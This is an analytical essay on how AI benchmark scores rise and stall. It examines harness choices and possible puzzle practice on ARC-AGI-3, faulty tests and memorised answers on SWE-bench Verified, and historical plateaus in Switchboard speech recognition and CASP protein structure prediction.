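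News reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a rise of 92 points, but the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the better model accounts for 55 points, and the change of harness adds the other 37. Comparing both models with the adapter instead requires Sol's adapter score on the hidden games. That score would probably be below OpenAI's 38.3% on the easier public games, so the better model would account for over 60 points, again more than the harness.

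The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar fault. It compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

Which harness is fair depends on what is being compared. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies and says a truly general system should cope with it. But Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that this makes it harder to treat providers equally. The adapter seems more natural for comparisons with people, because people keep their memories between moves.

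When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set, so Astra's 62.7% on the harder hidden games is probably already above the average person's score. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

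The harness may also have made the models of March 2026 look less capable than they were. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model run Python code to look up and process its earlier moves. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without it.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that a purpose-built harness helps on games its designers have seen and not on new ones, and The Decoder repeats the claim. But the paper names the three games the harness builders worked with, and the game with the 97.1% score is not among them. The builders did not have access to the other public games at the time. So the harness seems to have helped on an unseen game, if not on every one. With better memory, Opus 4.6 might have scored well above 0.50% overall, in which case the official curve starts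 too low.

The preview competition in August 2025 supports the same conclusion. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The later games were different, so this score should not be plotted on the same curve. But as with ARC-AGI-1, the near-zero scores at the start of the curve came from language models with little help, and other programs were already doing better.

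### What the colour code reveals

A language model receives an ARC grid as numbers from 0 to 9, without colours. The software that displays the puzzles to people shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

Both colours are right. Someone who knew the ten colours but not which number each stood for would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both, and a model with no knowledge of ARC would have no reason to mention colours. The example is strong evidence that Gemini 3 recognised the format.

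Chollet and colleagues believe that leading models have trained on so many similar puzzles that the hidden tasks no longer require much adaptation. They say they can't tell whether this happened by accident or on purpose. A developer could easily do it on purpose by having a model invent and solve puzzles, keeping the solutions that a program verifies, and training on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles.

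The colour code does not establish this second claim, about practice, because a model could learn the code by reading. The 800 public tasks have been online since 2019, along with papers, programs and discussions that use the code. One line of Gemini 3's reasoning also doesn't show how the model would have scored without the knowledge. Supporting the claim would require the training data or a comparison between models that had practised and models that had not.

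Hidden tasks were meant to protect against this problem, but they guard mainly against memorised answers. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues treated a score as overfitted if a system's results on the public and semi-private tasks differed by more than 10 points. By that rule, the test-time training system from Ekin Akyürek's team was overfitted, because it scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. A system trained on a million similar tasks would pass the check, because the training would help equally with both sets.

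The competition entries show more clearly how much training on similar puzzles helps, because their developers had to publish their methods. NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning system from 2024 and added a large amount of synthetic training data. The 2024 system scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC scored 24% with a model half the size. CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is solving, scored 4%. The extra puzzles probably explain much of NVARC's gain, but the team also started from a different model, and the hidden tasks were different.

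The main suspicion on ARC-AGI-3 concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. ARC Prize credits its score to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder compares that score with results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

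Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, but says his test cannot identify what Anthropic used. The difference in difficulty between the two tests could also explain the pattern. If a model is near the steep part of one test's curve and the flat part of the other's, its scores will improve by very different amounts, even without training for either test. Witness is at least the right kind of check, because it is private and its games are unpublished, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for than a famous test.

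### Did other tests speed up too?

Practice on coloured grids alone would not explain why scores on other tests accelerated when the ARC scores did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: its own index of many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; a programming test called WeirdML; and the time horizon from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

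For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, tested the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It chose the curve with the smallest prediction errors. This guards against the common mistake of choosing a flexible curve that fits past data it would not have predicted.

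Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described all three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit each individual measure nearly as well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than for that exact shape.

The advance that raised ARC scores was therefore not confined to ARC, which counts against practice as the sole cause and fits the view that reasoning models brought a real gain. But the three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, as it can for ARC puzzles. Developers can train models on all of these in the same way, so the wider acceleration may show that one kind of practice works in many subjects.

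Epoch AI did not hold budgets fixed either. It notes that models began to produce reasoning text, use more computing per question and receive more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so its split can't separate the effects of the three. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, is also the one that restricts what a model can do, allowing only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. This suggests that some of the acceleration on the other measures depends on looser limits, but the evidence is weak because WeirdML has only one year of data from before reasoning models.

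ARC-AGI-1 scores also sped up more, with their slope in log-odds rising about fivefold in 2024, compared with two- or threefold in Epoch AI's study. Some of the difference could come from a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, from training on puzzles, or from the prize money.

Vahdati and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that models have advanced in general. They found that all types of system lose about half to two-thirds of their score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which they take as a sign that none of the methods can reliably combine several rules. If models had become good at unfamiliar puzzles in general, their scores should not have fallen so far on a new set.

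But the drop from the first test to the second has shrunk over time. In May 2025 o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%, a factor of 18. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 fell from 93.0% to 68.8%, a loss of only about a quarter. A fixed limit on combining rules would not shrink that much in nine months. The log-odds gap between the two tests has changed much less, as one would expect if the second is simply harder.

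The drop to ARC-AGI-3 looks more serious, since Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% there. The 13% that Vahdati and colleagues list as the best result came from StochasticGoose on the preview games, so it does not show how a model that is good at the puzzles does on the games. The new format, the squared score and the harness's limited memory all lowered Opus's score, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

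### A run that would settle it

The decisive experiment would start from one pretrained model whose training data contained no ARC material. Researchers would make four versions of it: one trained in long reasoning, one trained on a large supply of ARC-like puzzles, one given both kinds of training, and one given neither. They would then test all four on newly written puzzles, with the same harness and series of token budgets. To make the puzzles harder to recognize as ARC, they could replace the numbers that usually represent colors with arbitrary symbols.

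If reasoning caused the jump, the version trained to reason but never shown such puzzles should score close to the version with both kinds of training. If practice caused it, the reasoning-only version should score close to an ordinary language model, and the version trained only on puzzles should do well. If scores rise a lot only when the two are combined, both explanations are partly right. Comparing the scores at each budget would show whether the answer depends on spending.

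Only a developer could run this comparison on a leading model, and removing every trace of ARC from the training data would be laborious. A smaller open model would be cheaper to use but might be too weak to show the effect. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize could run a simpler check itself by testing Opus 4.6, which predates the full release of the games, with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. At Astra's prices this would cost about $20,000. A score still close to zero would mean that the models themselves improved greatly between March and September, while a score of 30% or more would mean that the harness caused much of the early flat stretch.

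## What ended the stalls in curves that rose in stages?

Speech recognition and protein structure prediction both improved in stages, and in each field a new method ended the slow period. The programming test SWE-bench Verified looked like a third case in early 2026, when its best score had stopped rising and an audit found dozens of faulty tests.

### Speech recognition on telephone calls

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers score a speech recogniser on it by word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser inserts, leaves out or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. The curve falls as recognisers improve.

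Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) reviewed twenty years of scores in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. The last row comes from *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022).

| Date | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A strong recogniser of the time | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
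| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| By 2015 | Several laboratories, with deep neural networks | 12–14% |
| By 2015 | IBM's previous best | 10.4% |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| By 2022 | IBM | 4.3% |

The log-odds of accuracy (taken as one minus the error rate) rose by 0.23 a year between 1995 and 2000, but by only 0.07 a year between 2000 and 2004. They rose by another 0.72 over the eleven years to 2015, again an average of 0.07 a year. If nearly all of that rise came after 2011, the pace from 2011 to 2015 was about 0.18 a year. But the list has no record between 2004 and the first deep networks, so we can't tell from it how flat those years were. The 1995, 2000 and 2004 scores also come from different tests.

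Researchers may also have lost interest in Switchboard, so part of the stall before 2011 may reflect a lack of attempts. Saon and colleagues write that Switchboard became the standard test for this kind of work after a 2011 paper by Frank Seide's team showed large gains from deep networks.

There is better evidence that the old method had reached its limit. A recogniser of the 2000s divided speech into thousands of small sound categories and described each one with its own mixture of bell curves. Saon and colleagues recall that going beyond about 10,000 categories brought no improvement. They suspect that each category needed its own examples, whereas the categories in a neural network share most of what it learns. When they doubled their network's categories from 16,000 to 32,000, its error rate still fell from 12.0% to 11.7%. That gain is small, so the limit on categories was a symptom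 of the old method's trouble and probably not the main cause.

Once deep networks arrived, several laboratories could beat the 2004 score with much simpler systems. About 1.1 points of the later fall from 10.4% to 8.0% came from using more training audio (roughly 2,000 hours instead of 262) and adding another type of network. The other 1.3 points came from better language models, which estimate which words are likely to follow one another.

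Later progress seemed to approach a natural limit, the error rate of human transcribers, but researchers disagreed about what that rate was. Saon and colleagues used an estimate of about 4%, published in 1997. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft researchers had professional transcribers process the recordings as part of their normal work and measured an error rate of 5.9%. An IBM team repeated the exercise for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and concluded that machines had not yet matched people. Microsoft's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), gives the IBM figure as 5.1% and calls human performance a moving target.

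The reference transcripts also contained errors, which Faria and colleagues hired a linguist to correct. Most of the changes undid the work of a script that had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. The corrections lowered the error rates of six systems by 1.7 to 2.4 points, and the best system improved about as much as the worst. Combined with further changes to the scoring rules, they lowered IBM's record error rate from 4.3% to 2.3% without any change to its system's output.

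A fault of about two points can't explain a slow period at 15%, but it is a large part of the remaining error at 4.3%. A curve that levelled off there would have looked like the end of progress. On the corrected transcripts, the two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. IBM's system had an advantage over them because it received the recordings already cut into utterances. The team behind the 4.3% record also acknowledged that most of the test speakers appeared in its training data and that it had tuned settings on the test.

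### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, the CASP contest gives research groups the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just worked out. The groups typically have three weeks to predict those shapes. The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of the chain's alpha-carbon atoms (one per amino acid) that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If those percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, the score is 60. A score around 20 means a largely random model, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

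According to the same history, scores improved mainly on targets of intermediate difficulty between the third and fifth contests (1998 to 2002). Better search tools found increasingly distant relatives whose shapes were already known, which helped because related proteins keep nearly the same fold even when their sequences have become very different. The tools helped little with proteins that had no detectable relative of known shape. Methods based on the physics of folding had some successes with small proteins but did not scale to large ones.

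DeepMind entered its neural-network system AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Although the targets change in every contest, an easier set can't explain the 2020 result, because every group faced the same proteins. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold 2's Z-scores for GDT_TS, which measure how far a group stands above the average group, were two to three times those of the runners-up. Other groups had also improved a great deal since the previous contest.

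Crystallographers can test predictions without relying on rankings, by using a predicted shape to help work out the real one from X-ray data. This works only if the prediction is accurate enough. In earlier rounds, assessors did not try it with the hardest targets, because almost no predictions were. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* found useful predictions at every level of difficulty in 2020, and laboratories used predictions to solve some of the target structures. By this strict standard, the change on the hardest targets came with AlphaFold 2, though the 2018 version could have improved considerably on its predecessors without meeting the standard.

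CASP's assessors have long tried to adjust for difficulty. They rank the targets by how much of each protein the closest known structure covers and by how similar the two sequences are, then average the ranks. This measures how hard a target is to predict by copying known relatives, so it is less informative for a system that relies on them less. The AlphaFold 2 model most useful to crystallographers was of a protein whose closest known relative shared only 9.8% of its sequence.

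Another adjustment can conceal progress. Assessors often score large proteins in pieces, and *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* explains that they decide where to cut partly by checking whether any group correctly predicted how two neighbouring pieces fit together. If one did, they may score the two as a single, harder piece, so better predictions tend to make the next test harder. Target structures had also been getting larger since the 2014 contest.

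Assessors had a simpler tool for comparing the 2022 and 2024 contests, a program that entered both and hardly changed. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* uses ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold 2, as this control. The scores are for single protein chains on GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 71.6 | 77.4 | +5.8 |
| ColabFold | 64.7 | 72.2 | +7.5 |
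| Lead over ColabFold | 6.9 | 5.2 | −1.7 |

The best score appears to rise by almost 6 points, but the rise disappears with the control, and the assessors report no obvious progress. ColabFold got newer databases and model weights in between, which may have raised its score, so the table probably exaggerates how much easier the targets became. The best groups may still have improved slightly. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes moderate progress on complexes of several chains, with the best score for how well the chains fit together rising from 0.55 to 0.59 out of 1.

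### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests taken from the project's own fix. The model doesn't see these tests, and it gets no credit if any of them fail.

| Date | Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score |
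|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | 82.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 95.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | | 97.0% |

The last column is from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which tests nearly every model with the same simple harness. Zvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5* recorded the 80.9% as a new high.

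Scores slowed only briefly. The highest score reported by developers did not change from November until early April. In Vals AI's results, the log-odds of the best score rose by 0.37 from August to November and by 0.14 in the next three months, when Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.8%. They then rose by 1.6 in the four months to June. A pause of three to five months is too short to count as a stall on most benchmarks, though it seemed long compared with the pace of progress in 2025.

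Changes in measurement make the curve harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's developers used 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic later used all of them. Epoch AI also rebuilt its harness and raised its token limits on 12 February 2026, in the middle of the slow period, and scores rose significantly.

Later that month, OpenAI argued that the test itself was to blame. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

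- In 49 tasks, the tests demand one particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check for things the description does not ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a fix for three.
- The other 7 have assorted problems.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without knowing the answers, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or just under 84%. That ceiling would explain the slowdown. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is only 0.35 in ordinary log-odds, but about 1.2 when the log-odds are calculated with a ceiling of 84% instead of 100%.

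The ceiling was not that firm, however, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI's reviewers had called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". Vals AI scored GPT-5.2 at 75.8%, or 379 tasks. If those included the 31, the model solved about 348 of the 418 sound tasks and failed about 70. That figure is rough because the two counts come from different runs, but the leading models still had many sound tasks left to solve when the record stopped rising.

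The results by task length are consistent with this. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes but only 43% of those that take one to four hours. By July, Opus 5 solved 90% of the longer tasks with the same tests, so most of Opus 4.6's failures on those tasks were not caused by tests that no model could pass.

#### How did models get past 84%?

Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51. Its score of 93.9% surprised people who had accepted a lower limit. One commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had not been sure that such a score was possible.

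A model can get past a stall if it already knows the answers. The projects are public, so their code and release notes are likely to be in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns, and each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and approximately which version of the software it came from.

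A skilled model could also pass some of the faulty tests. A model that has learned how a project names its functions may guess the name the tests require, and a thorough one may fix two related bugs that the description leaves out. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, but Opus 5 scored above that range too.

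In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation on SWE-bench scores. A Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability that the solver had memorised it. Anthropic then removed every task on which any tested model's solution looked memorised. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each version of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank most on SWE-bench Verified, where it lost 3.5 of its 13 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, although it acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorised some of the harder tasks.

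That filter looks for copied code and comments. It could miss a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes the rest itself, and remembering the name is enough for the tests that require it. SWE-bench Pro, a harder test on which OpenAI found much less memorised material, provides better evidence. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the log-odds rose by 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro. A large part of the April jump was therefore probably real.

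It is harder to be confident about the scores above 95%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks that take a person more than an hour and failed 18 of the shorter ones. A model that remembered the fixes could produce this pattern, because the time a task takes a person has little effect on whether a model remembers the fix. A very capable model could also produce it if its only remaining obstacles were a few faulty tests among the shorter tasks.

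Faulty tests can also pass bad solutions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Faulty tests can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so the ceiling can't be worked out just by counting the tests that are too strict.

### One S-curve per method

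A common way to describe a staged rise is to give each method an S-curve of its own and add them up:

$$S(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\,\sigma\big(k_i(t-t_i)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, *L*ᵢ is the number of points method *i* eventually contributes, *t*ᵢ is the date by which it has contributed half of them, and *k*ᵢ is the steepness of its curve. Two methods produce two visible stages only if their midpoints, *t*ᵢ, are far enough apart. If both contribute equally and each takes four years to go from 10% to 90% of its contribution, midpoints two years apart produce a total that looks like a single S. With midpoints eight years apart, progress halfway between them falls to about a tenth of its top speed, which most people would call a stall.

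*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses a different form. It models METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit, and it multiplies the technologies instead of adding them:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\big)$$

The function *b* is an S-curve for the base model, and *r* is an S-curve for reasoning, with *r* set to zero for models without it. In the sum, a new method adds the same number of points whatever came before, while in the product, reasoning adds little to a weak base model. The product seems closer to how methods develop in practice. For example, IBM trained its deep networks on sound labels that the old bell-curve system had assigned to the recordings.

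The fitted curve for base models was steepest in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to be steepest in June 2026. These estimates are fragile, because a single S-curve fitted to the same 15 models is steepest in June 2025, a year before the reasoning curve. The single curve also fits better, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential curve. According to the paper, this comparison is unfair because the fits minimised different errors. Still, the data give no reason to prefer two curves to one.

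A more basic objection to the whole approach is that enough S-curves can fit any rising record. Each S-curve has three parameters, so five of them have as many parameters as that data set has models. A best-score curve is already a staircase, so placing a very steep S-curve at the date of each record would reproduce it exactly but predict nothing about the next record. The paper acknowledges that it tested its curves only on the data used to fit them and that its model has more parameters than METR's.

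The idea can be tested when the methods are identified independently of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* does this in part, because it identifies the reasoning models in advance. CASP has a stronger control in ColabFold, an entry whose method stays nearly the same from one contest to the next. The gap between ColabFold and the best group therefore measures what newer methods have added, which was 5.2 points in 2024.

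### Telling one stall from another

The table compares three causes of a stall, adapted from Ott and colleagues' list. Researchers can check most of the signs during the stall.

| What to check | Missing method | Faulty items | Lost interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attempts | Many, none much better | Many, bunched at one score | Few |
| More data or computing for the old method | Little gain | Little gain | Clear gain |
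| Review of the failed items | The systems are wrong | The key or the tests are wrong | The systems are wrong |
| Other tests of the same skill | Also slow | Keep rising | Rise if people work on them |
| The next record | A new kind of system | A corrected test, or a system that knows the answers | A known method, newly applied |

The evidence on whether lost interest caused the stalls is mixed. The record on Montezuma's Revenge stood from 2016 to 2018 although researchers kept trying, which counts against lost interest as the cause. But the slow years on ARC-AGI-1 included one with no listed competition.

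CASP's hardest targets are the clearest case of a stall caused by the lack of a suitable method. Groups competed every two years, the existing tools kept improving results on easier proteins, and a new kind of system ended the stall. The lack of progress on single chains since 2022 is harder to classify. Lost interest doesn't explain it, since many groups are still trying, but a shrinking lead over ColabFold could mean either that AlphaFold 2's successors need another idea or that little accuracy is left to gain.

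Most of the evidence also suggests that progress on Switchboard stalled before 2011 because researchers lacked a better method. Enlarging the old system had stopped helping, faulty transcripts accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points of error, and the next record came from a new kind of system. The evidence is weakest on the number of attempts, because nobody seems to have recorded how many teams tried to beat the 2004 score and failed.

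SWE-bench Verified fits none of the three columns well. Dozens of models were tested on it, and the review of failures found faults in the test, yet the record score rose by 13 points in April without any correction to the test. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose at the same time. The most likely explanation is a short pause between generations of models, followed by a real gain that looked somewhat larger because the models were familiar with the answers.

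Repairing the tests would help separate capability from memory. Where the hidden tests require a name that the task description doesn't mention, researchers could replace it with a new name and state that name in the description. A capable model would pass, while a model that had relied on memory would tend to lose points, especially if it kept using the old name.
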